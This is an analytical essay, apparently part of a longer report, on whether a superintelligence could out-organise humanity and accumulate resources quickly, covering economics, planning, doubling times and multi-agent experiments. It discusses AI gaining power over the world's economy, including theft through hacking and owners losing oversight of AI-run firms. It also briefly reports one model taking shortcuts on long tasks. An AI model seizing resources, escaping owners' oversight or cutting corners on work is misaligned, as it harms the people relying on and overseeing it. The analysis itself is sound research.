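# Could a superintelligent system out-organise humanity, and how fast could it gather resources?

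## What the question asks and how the argument runs

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists. Researchers disagree about how much one could accomplish in the physical world, and how soon. Some expect it to run laboratories, companies and factories so much better than people do that it would gather wealth, machines and energy at an unprecedented pace. Sceptics reply that even a very clever planner would need time to build motors, power stations and chip plants.

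The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) imagined a machine that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning accelerating growth of AI capability once AI systems do the work of improving AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) builds on the idea and quotes Good's remark that such a machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". Good's passage discusses designing the machines but not how long they would take to build.

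Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, applied the reasoning to the physical economy in two podcast interviews, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* in 2023 and 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* in 2024. He argued that machines able to build more machines could double the stock of physical equipment within months. Writers now use the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. The newest full statement of the argument is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* by Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving.

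Whether a system could gather resources is a separate question from whether it would want to. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* includes Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that cognitive ability is largely independent of final goals. On this view, an estimate of a system's abilities does not predict what it would try to do.

### Three forms of superintelligence

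Bostrom separates three ways of exceeding human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

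Physics allows thinking much faster than ours. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a rough calculation based on transistors switching billions of times a second and the fastest neurons firing about a hundred times. Even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is an argument about what is possible, not a forecast of any actual system. But to a mind running that fast, a machine tool with a six-month delivery time would take 5,000 subjective years to arrive. Bostrom notes that such a mind would find the outside world very slow, and could only partly cope by being tiny or living in a virtual environment.

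*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists other weaknesses of the collective form: the task has to split into parts that workers can do in parallel, and the workers spend effort communicating. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Bostrom expects each form to be able to create the others eventually, so in the long run all three could carry out the same tasks. Over a few years the differences matter, and the collective form is closest to present practice, in which companies run many copies of a model at once.

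Each of those copies is an AI agent, meaning a running copy of an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by how long a human would need for the tasks they can complete, usually at a success rate of 50% or 80%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces that length from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). By then the best models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Agents can also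 operate ordinary software. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Agents are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage far shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmark trends suggest. Agents in December 2026 are therefore fast, numerous and strong wherever a computer can check the answer, but they are still well short of doing "nearly all cognitive work".

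### Organisational capacity

Organisational capacity is the ability to divide a large task among many workers, combine their results and change the plan when it isn't working. It is measured by how much the group achieves with given resources. If two shipyards have the same cranes and the same number of workers, the one that launches more ships has the greater organisational capacity. Launching more ships by hiring more people does not, by itself, show greater capacity.

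Large organisations can be cleverer than any of their members but still be slow. In the reading-group guide's example, an employee of the retailer Target may react at once if someone steals chewing gum, but the company as a whole made its decisions months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

The value of better organisation is harder to estimate, and science makes a good test case. One commenter on the guide counted significant advances from 1800 to 2000 and found that the number per scientist had fallen by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, saying that nobody can read most of what the scientific community produces or steer money to the right problems. Other participants answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The count was unpublished, and it fits both explanations.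 An AI system that organised research well could recover an enormous loss if poor organisation caused the decline, but if the remaining problems are just harder, they will be harder for the AI system too.

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that an AI system might have, including strategic planning and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later guide from the same reading group, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world's civilisation. Out-organising humanity in that sense is much harder than out-organising one company. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence would convert into power so readily. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison,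 since the elephant has a far larger brain but no corresponding mastery of the world. His objection is a good reason to judge organisational capacity by results rather than infer it from test scores.

### Existing resources and new ones

Resource accumulation is growth in the money, machines, materials, energy and computing power that a system controls. The system can take over existing resources or produce more, and it faces different obstacles in each case.

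A system can take over existing stock quickly, since a purchase may take only days. But other people own almost all of it, and the system can buy only what they are willing to sell. Theft, which Bostrom's list includes under hacking, doesn't require the owner's consent, but it doesn't add to the total stock. A system that began with 1% of the world's machines would own all of them after fewer than seven doublings. Prices would rise long before that. Binder expects that in an automation boom investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and that physical goods would at first become more expensive.

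New production isn't bound by that ceiling, at least until natural resources run short, but physical processes such as the curing of concrete and the cooling of steel limit it. Actuators matter most here. An actuator is a device that turns energy and a control signal into physical motion, such as a motorised robot joint. An AI system without actuators can act on the physical world only through people or through machines that people operate, and every actuator it gains has to be machined and assembled.

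Confusing the two routes makes growth look easier than it is. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman considers an AI chip that costs about $30,000 and does work worth $100 an hour. It earns back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. A single buyer could therefore double its stock of chips every fortnight for as long as sellers had chips to sell. The world's total stock could not keep growing that fast, because more chips eventually require more chip plants. Shulman makes this point himself, noting that TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of around $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth around $100 billion. He also warned Patel that in a fast build-out, the financial return on a machine would diverge from the time it takes to physically reproduce it.

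### Doubling time

Most of the dispute comes down to one number, the doubling time: how long a growing quantity takes to double. If a stock grows continuously at rate *g* per year, its doubling time is

*T* = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*

and after *t* years it is 2^(*t*/*T*) times its original size. At a growth rate of 5% a year, roughly that of the world economy today, *T* is about 14 years.

| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate per year | Doublings in ten years | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
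|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.5% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 35% | 5 | 32 |
| 1 year | 69% | 10 | 1,024 |
| 3 months | 277% | 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

The bottom row is not a ten-year forecast, because energy use that doubled every three months would exceed the energy in the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere in under four years. By Shulman's figures, that sunlight carries roughly 10,000 times the energy that humanity uses.

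Doubling times can also be used to estimate when a fast-growing party would overtake everyone else. Suppose a system starts with 1% of the world's industrial equipment, while the other 99% doubles every 20 years. If the system's equipment doubles every two years, it overtakes the rest of the world combined after about 15 years. A one-year doubling time shortens this to seven years, and a three-month doubling time shortens it to about 20 months. Governments and competitors could respond in many more ways over 15 years than over 20 months.

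Published claims span most of this range and go beyond it. Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy and Shulman estimates months, while Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for weekly doublings. History provides weak evidence for such short doubling times. The economist Robin Hanson, whose estimates Bostrom cites, put the doubling time of the world economy at 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial society. The two transitions shortened it by factors of about 250 and 140, and a third of similar size would bring it to around two weeks. But two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and Bostrom places little weight on the pattern.

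### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for very fast accumulation runs as follows.

1. AI organisations could escape limits that bind human ones. The theory is in "Which limits of human organisations an AI organisation could escape", and the experiments are in "How well groups of AI agents organise work now".
2. Better organisation yields more output from the same workers and machines. The evidence is in "What better direction could get from existing workers and machines".
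3. AI can direct machines that replace human physical labour. "Robot joints, motors and hands, and how fast they can be made" covers the hardware this would take.
4. Those machines can be reproduced quickly. The calculations are in "How fast a fully automated economy could double", and the section on robot joints compares them with actual manufacturing.
5. No needed input expands too slowly. "How one slow input can hold back the rest" sets out the economics, and "Batteries and electricity supply" and "The supply of computing power" examine the likeliest culprits.

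A superintelligence could therefore accumulate resources very fast. The section "Whether growth would speed up later, and what would finally stop it" covers how long it could keep this up.

Premises 1 and 2 concern better organisation, which raises output from what already exists, but only up to a limit. A manager who got five times as much out of every factory on Earth would achieve a little over two doublings, and the same method would not produce another. Sustained doubling requires machines that make machines, so it depends on premises 3 to 5. Binder's version drops the first two premises. He assumes AI that matches human workers at a competitive cost, with no new technology and no superintelligence, and still gets a doubling time of about a year. Evidence that AI organisations suffer from every human failing would therefore answer much of the case for out-organising humanity, but it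 would not undermine Binder's calculation.

Premise 5 is vulnerable in a different way, because it covers every input. A single bottleneck, meaning an input that is needed, hard to replace and slow to expand, makes it false. How much this weakens the argument depends on how slowly that input expands. If electricity could double only every four years and industry found no way to use less of it per unit of output, the doubling time of production would also approach four years. That is a quarter of the pace Binder calculates, but more than three times the pace at which the world economy grows today.

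## Which limits of human organisations an AI organisation could escape

Premise 1 needs an account of what holds human organisations back. The economists' account began with the question of why companies exist: if market prices can guide people to make what others want, why do so many people spend the working day following a manager's instructions? Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, answered that using a market has its own costs, which economists call transaction costs. Dourado's essay of the same title lists the main ones: finding out prices, and negotiating contracts that cover everything that might go wrong. A manager avoids many of these costs by telling an employee what to do.

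Giving orders has its own costs, which rise as a firm grows. According to the business school IMD's account of Coase's rule, a firm stops growing when handling one more transaction in-house would cost as much as leaving it to the market. Anything that made internal organisation cheaper would therefore let firms grow larger.

Part of the internal cost comes from the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an owner, relies on an agent (here a human employee, not an AI agent) who has different aims and usually knows more about the job. Firms spend money on supervisors, bonuses and audits to manage this problem, and they also lose work that employees skip because nobody would notice.

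Managers also have limited attention. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites an estimate that conscious, deliberate reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. A chief executive therefore works from summaries, and each layer of staff that summarises leaves something out.

People pass on skills slowly. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) repeat the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. A master welder, for example, can pass the skill to an apprentice only through several years of training.

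A successful company can't make another one like itself. Gwern points out in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary widely in efficiency, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they don't replicate. A division spun off from a large company may have none of its parent's strengths. If companies could reproduce, the descendants of one superb firm from 50 years ago might run every industry by now.

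These limits come from people, but modern firms also use computers. An old forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, quotes Muehlhauser, a writer on machine intelligence, who argued that organisations inherit the limits of their members' skull-sized brains, whereas an AI system could fill a warehouse. The post's author replied that organisations already use warehouses of computers. This affects the comparison because an AI organisation's rivals will be human firms that also use AI.

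### What changes when the workers are software

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that people who picture advanced AI as a very smart assistant overlook the advantages digital workers have as a group. He imagines a company with AI systems in every job, each able to do basically anything a human can. The company could copy its workers, merge what they learn, put more thought into any decision, distil specialists from general models, and evolve. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, so his essay is more useful as a list of mechanisms to check than as a forecast.

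Copying AI workers avoids the slow hiring and training that human workers need. Once a company has one AI engineer as good as Google's best, it can run a million copies and spread the cost of training over all of them. It can also copy whole teams that work well together. Patel thinks copying would also deal with the principal-agent problem, since Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive.

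The trouble is that copies make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors, within a firm and between firms, don't cancel out. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* workers each forecast next year's demand, each forecast is typically wrong by *σ*, and the errors of any two workers have correlation *ρ*. The average of their forecasts is then typically wrong by

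*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If each worker's estimate is typically off by 10% (*σ*) and 1,000 workers err independently (*ρ* = 0), their average is off by about 0.3%. If the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.5, the average is off by about 7%, and adding a million more copies would not help. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A firm could lower *ρ* by using different models, but would lose some of the shared outlook that makes copies easy to coordinate.

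Copies that agree with one another may still disagree with their owner. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI system to writing a contract. The designer can't specify every case in advance, so can't be sure what the trained system is optimising. Copying removes conflict among the managers but could give them all the same wrong aim.

Patel proposes merging as a remedy for the problem of executives who see only summaries. A central system, "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, would send out specialised copies and take back what each had learned from customers, engineers and markets. It might absorb this knowledge through written summaries, the numerical representations that models use internally, or edits to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

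Written summaries lose information, as ordinary management reports do. The other two routes are unsolved technical problems at this scale. Training a model on new experience can damage what it already knew, and the central system would have to decide which conflicting lessons from a million copies to keep. Patel compares the process to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. The analogy leaves out the hard part, which is learning, because the larger model learns nothing from the exchange. He also predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but according to a footnote to the essay, firms may prefer to keep a narrow channel between models because it forces the sender to compress information into something useful.

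Scaling removes the limit on managerial attention. A human firm has one chief executive with limited working hours, but the AI firm Patel describes can give any role as much thought as it is willing to buy computing power for. He suggests that $100 billion a year might be a sensible budget for Google's top decision-maker. The section "The supply of computing power" covers whether the chips would exist.

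The owners would struggle to follow this thinking. Patel expects a worse principal-agent problem at the top, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". Shareholders could judge a five-year strategy only by its results, up to five years later. This problem mostly affects whose purposes the firm would serve. It would limit the firm only if owners or regulators insisted on understanding decisions before approving them.

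Distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce some of a larger one's abilities, removes the cost of training specialists one at a time. A company could pay once for a data-centre operator that can handle every component, then run it at every site. Patel expects these specialists to differ in skills but share most facts, because facts take little room to store. He notes that Llama-7B, a small language model, already stores more facts about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert knows. However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that machine-learning systems, which handle common patterns well, can fail in unusual situations with little or no data. A narrow specialist has less general ability to fall back on in such situations.

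A firm made of software can escape the limit on evolution that Gwern identified, because it can replicate and so a good design can spread. Patel imagines 100 AI copies of Elon Musk, each starting a hardware company in a different industry with $100 million.

Selecting good organisations still requires an unbiased test, though. Gwern describes a fast inner process, such as a company's planning, which may be systematically wrong, and a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy, which is unbiased. Bankruptcy gives one bit of information, survival or failure, about millions or billions of decisions. An AI firm could plan far faster than a human one, but this would not speed up the outer process, because customers would wear out their cars at the same rate and loans would fall due on the same dates. Patel accepts that a firm which grows too large risks making decisions that no longer fit the market.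 Replication therefore helps much more with spreading a good design than with finding out which design is good.

By Coase's rule, all this would make firms larger. The change might be abrupt. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries.

### Hayek's objection to a single planner

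Coase's rule implies that if internal costs fell far enough, one firm would absorb the whole economy. Economists have argued about whether such an economy could work since 1920, in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories and machines, there would be no market prices for them, and so no way to choose efficiently between their uses. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. In Lange's version, the board would raise a price when there was a shortage and lower it when there was a surplus.

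Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He conceded that if a planner had all the relevant data, finding the best allocation would be a mathematical problem with known conditions for its solution. But no single mind has all the data. Much of it is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is going home half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. The people on the spot know these things but may never write them down, and they can use what they know only if the decision is theirs. Prices let them respond to distant events without a full report. If a mine floods and tin becomes more expensive, manufacturers use less tin, even if they haven't heard about the flood.

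### When central control wins

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a small model of this dispute. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. All three can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How hard each tries depends on the share of the proceeds they expect, which depends on who owns the cafés, because an owner who leaves the arrangement keeps the café.

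The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value. The three parties can join the business one at a time in six possible orders, and each is paid the average of what it adds on joining. The managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters takes part. In two of the six orders, a given manager joins last and completes the whole business (weight 1/3). In one order, the manager joins when only headquarters is there (weight 1/6). In the other three, headquarters has not yet joined, so the manager is effectively alone (weight 1/2).

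Let *v* be what an extra unit of a manager's effort adds when the manager works with headquarters and one café. The coordination gain λ, which is at least 1, multiplies *v* when headquarters directs both cafés together. The local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *v* that a manager with a café could add alone. Let *G* be what the extra effort adds in the complete business.

If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager's reward for extra effort is

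*G*/3 + λ*v*/6

There is no third term, because a manager without a café produces nothing alone. If each manager owns a café, the reward is

*G*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2

The *G*/3 terms cancel. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, and multiplying by six gives

λ > 1 + 3α

For α = 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6, which means joint direction must make a manager's extra effort more than 60% more valuable. If managers could achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain would be enough. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even when λ is somewhat below the threshold.

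The result reverses if local knowledge can't be transferred. Suppose each café is useless without its own manager's knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when only one manager has joined, the other café produces nothing, so the reward of the manager who joined doesn't include the coordination gain. The table gives the reward for extra effort in units of *v*, leaving out *G*/3.

| | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés | With α = 0.2 and λ = 2 |
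|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge can be transferred | λ/6 | 1/6 + α/2 | Headquarters ownership is better, 0.33 to 0.27 |
| Local knowledge can't be transferred | 1/6 | 1/6 + α/2 | Manager ownership is better, 0.27 to 0.17 |

In the bottom row, manager ownership is better however large λ is, provided that managers can achieve something alone. Headquarters' incentives are the same under either arrangement, so they can't offset this advantage, and the algebra leads to Hayek's conclusion.

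Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI moves more of the economy from the bottom row to the top. It makes old records easy to search, extracts unwritten skill from recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns that no person knew. Even older computers could do some of this. In the 1980s, headquarters at the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

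Attention enters through a second version of the model, with *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their businesses at once. Central ownership then wins if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 managers and α = 0.2, headquarters needs a λ above 12 if it can handle ten businesses, but only above 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI raises *K*, the number of businesses headquarters can handle, because by 2025 a model could take in hundreds to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up more as needed. The formula assumes that λ stays the same however many businesses headquarters coordinates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption.

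The model shows which quantities matter but not how large they are in any real industry. It also assumes that managers work harder when they have something to fall back on. If AI managers did not need this incentive, the α term would disappear and any coordination gain would favour the centre.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence of centralisation in American retail, where the four largest firms' share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest more in information technology also tend to grow larger. This evidence supports the model only weakly, because mergers and cheap imports could have produced much of the same trend, and a company can grow while leaving decisions to its branches.

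### What would keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might stay partly decentralised. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to steer itself because instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive, and a trading system beside the exchange can react before a distant headquarters has received the news. Designers can't foresee every situation, so local systems may need authority to act when something unexpected happens. Governments can block mergers, restrict the pooling of data or require a human pilot, and people may prefer a human judge. Local control may also work better in turbulent periods, when quick reactions matter more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

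That forecast fits office work and retail better than a rapid industrial build-out. Nobody knows some local facts until somebody checks, such as that the soil under a new factory differs from the survey or that a delivery contains the wrong bolts. A central system can learn these facts only through sensors or people at the site, and it would need far more of them if it were building in thousands of new places at once. It is even harder to find out what people would pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, because they may not know until they see it.

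### Computing the plan

Even with all the facts in one place, somebody would have to turn them into a plan. The statistician Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, examined how hard that would be using linear programming, a method for finding the quantities of each product that maximise a weighted total of output within given limits on resources. With the best methods guaranteed to find a solution, the work grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a problem with 1,000 times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long.

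The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for 12 million variables in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to a buyer in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different variables. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables, and the computation takes about 1,000 years. Setting only the prices and letting people trade at them is as hard as computing the whole plan. A market, in which pairs of traders bargain with each other, can approach workable prices much faster.

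Supporters of planning have offered faster methods. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, a pro-planning paper, repeats a Soviet economist's estimate that solving the equations would keep the world's whole population busy for millions of years. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott proposed an algorithm whose computation grows only roughly in proportion to the number of products. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that this algorithm solves an easier problem, because it adds up the resources needed after somebody has done the difficult part of deciding what to make and how.

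Newer algorithms are a better answer. They give up the guarantee and instead take many steps that each need little computation and suit modern chips. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested one on eleven very large linear programs and solved eight of them to within 1% of the optimum inside six days. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *D-PDLP*, spread a related method across eight H100 AI chips and solved three problems with about 127 million variables each in 8 to 29 minutes. Shalizi's problem is nearly 100 times larger. If the time grew only in proportion to size, the same hardware would need about two days at the rate of the slowest of the three, assuming enough memory. It might well take longer, because solving time depends on more than size, and one of the three problems took more than three times as long as another of almost the same size. Even so, 1,000 years now looks far too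 long.

Shalizi's other objections have held up better. Real production has fixed costs. An airline, for example, can't fly half an aeroplane to save half the fuel. Fixed costs turn planning from a linear programming problem into one of a class with no known efficient general method, although they also undermine the proofs that markets are efficient. People also lie to planners about what their factories can do. Finally, a planner must decide how much weight to give each product before the computation can start. A firm can use profit, but profit is a claim on other people's goods, and it makes no sense for a whole economy to maximise its claims on itself.

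Some critics hold that no computer, however fast, could plan an economy. *The Political Economy of Complexity* (2022) argues that planning is a non-computable problem. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) presents a formal result of this kind but says that it does not rule out an omniscient planner. Such results mean that no procedure can solve every conceivable case, but a working planner doesn't need to. Shalizi says the difficulty is "complexity, not computability", so more planning becomes feasible as computers improve. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, treats the computation problem as more or less settled but calls the argument from knowledge "still very valid".

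Simulations have not settled whether a central planner can outperform markets. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) ran a planner and two kinds of market through the same artificial economies. The planner scored 0.11 in the final test worlds, against 0.27 for the better market (lower is better). Fernández Salguero explains why this shows little about real economies. The planner could use the table of what each industry needs from the others and the market firms could not, so the design largely assumes away the problem Hayek raised. In a typical world, about 41% of industries also had no firms.

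### Outdoing firms and replacing markets

Gwern and Shalizi both quote an image from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a Martian looks at Earth through a telescope that shows organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines. Most of the view is green, because most people work inside organisations, under some form of planning. An AI organisation could bring much more activity under its own planning without eliminating market transactions.

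An AI firm could outperform any human firm with far less than all five of Patel's advantages. Copying skilled workers and giving managers more attention would help a great deal, even if merging never worked. The firm could still buy materials at market prices and check its plans against its profits. Shared errors and rare cases would reduce its lead, but the theory doesn't rule one out. Whether present systems have such a lead has to be measured, as covered in "How well groups of AI agents organise work now".

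The claim that one system could replace markets is much stronger. The system would have to collect facts that nobody has recorded, weigh millions of products against one another, and find a substitute for profit and loss to test its plans. Faster computers help with the arithmetic but don't solve most of these problems.

Rapid resource accumulation requires only the weaker claim, at least at first. A system with a narrow goal, such as more industrial equipment, also avoids part of the weighting problem, because it doesn't have to rank everything that everyone wants. Shalizi accepts that profit is not the only clear goal that could guide a planner. But the outside test becomes less useful as the system grows. A firm with 1% of the world's steel plants can compare its costs with the market price of steel, but a firm that owned all the steel plants and all the factories that use steel could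 measure its output without having an outside price to help it judge whether the steel was worth making.

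## How well groups of AI agents organise work now

The firm that Patel imagines doesn't exist yet, but companies already run groups of AI agents, and researchers have measured how well some of them divide work and combine the results. Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent directs several others, outperformed a single copy of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal test. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more computing power rather than organising better. The most informative experiments give the team and the single agent the same amount of computing power, or compare a team with the same number of agents working separately.

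### When a team beats a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues varied how agents worked together while keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. They ran 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Some agents worked alone. Others worked separately and pooled their answers, reported to a coordinator, messaged one another directly, or had both a coordinator and direct messages.

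Teams of AI agents gained most on financial analysis, where agents under a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that messaged one another directly scored 9.2% higher than a single agent. But on a planning benchmark, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower.

The fixed budget explains much of this range. Each member of a team gets only a share of the tokens and spends some of that share on messages. Financial analysis suits teams despite this, because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its debts, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. In the planning tasks, each step depends on the steps before it. A single agent can see all the earlier steps, while a team member sees only what the other agents put in their messages, and a missing detail can ruin the plan. Teams also struggled with office tasks that involved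 16 software tools, because the divided budget left each agent too few tokens to use them properly.

Mistakes spread further in some teams than in others. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, because nobody checked an agent's work before it went into the final answer. Teams with a coordinator that checked the work first amplified errors 4.4 times.

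Extra agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. A team can improve only on tasks that one agent would fail. As the agent gets better, fewer of those tasks remain, but the coordination overhead stays. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time, even a perfect team could raise the success rate by only ten percentage points.

The 45% figure is a rough guide at best. The statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back to test it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (October 2026) found the opposite pattern, with teams of four or five workers gaining most on easy programming tasks. Those teams cost more and took longer than the single agent, so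 the results may differ because the newer teams could spend more.

### Locks, managers and forums

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried much larger groups in January 2026. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company ran hundreds of agents on a single project and had to reorganise them twice.

At first all the agents had equal status. Each one looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its entry. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time change the file. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting for it. Adding agents can't fix this kind of delay. If each agent needed the lock for 40% of the time a task takes, the group could finish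 at most 2.5 tasks in that time, whether it had 20 agents or 2,000.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had edited the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem from beginning to end.

The third arrangement had planners, workers and a judge. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for specific areas. Workers finished their assigned tasks without consulting one another. After each cycle the judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh, which kept agents from drifting off course. Dividing the work in advance removed most of the need for workers to coordinate, and the hard tasks were now assigned. Cursor also tried an "integrator" to check quality and resolve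 conflicts, but dropped it because it held up the workers, who could resolve conflicts themselves.

With this system, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines in about a week. Lin found GPT-5.2 better at such long projects than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. The trial shows that agents can work on one body of code for a week without disrupting each other's work. It is much weaker evidence of organisational capacity, because a line count does not measure how well the browser works, and Cursor had no human team or single agent build the same browser for comparison.

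In a later experiment, teams with a manager did worse than teams of equals. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from speeding up programs for AI chips to writing formal proofs, and a scorer could grade every attempt. Most teams had ten equal agents, who shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it had scored. In the managed teams, one agent assigned the work and the others could report only to it. These teams did worse on all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two arrangements. On one, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager, and learned of each other's discoveries only through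 it.

The difference in tasks probably explains why Cursor's planners helped and this manager didn't. Cursor's agents were building different parts of one product and mainly needed to avoid interfering with each other's work. Because Wang and colleagues' agents were all working on the same problem, and only the best answer counted, they mainly needed to hear quickly about anything that worked. Both trials went badly whenever every result had to pass through one agent.

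### How large a team should be

Wang and colleagues compared ways of grouping AI agents, with enough computing power to run 100 at once. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they tried both. A single team's score fell on all four tasks as it grew from 64 agents to 100.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose that teams of a certain size score *μ* on average, and that their scores vary with standard deviation *σ*. If a scorer picks the best of *N* separate teams, the expected result is

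*μ* + *σ* × *a*(*N*)

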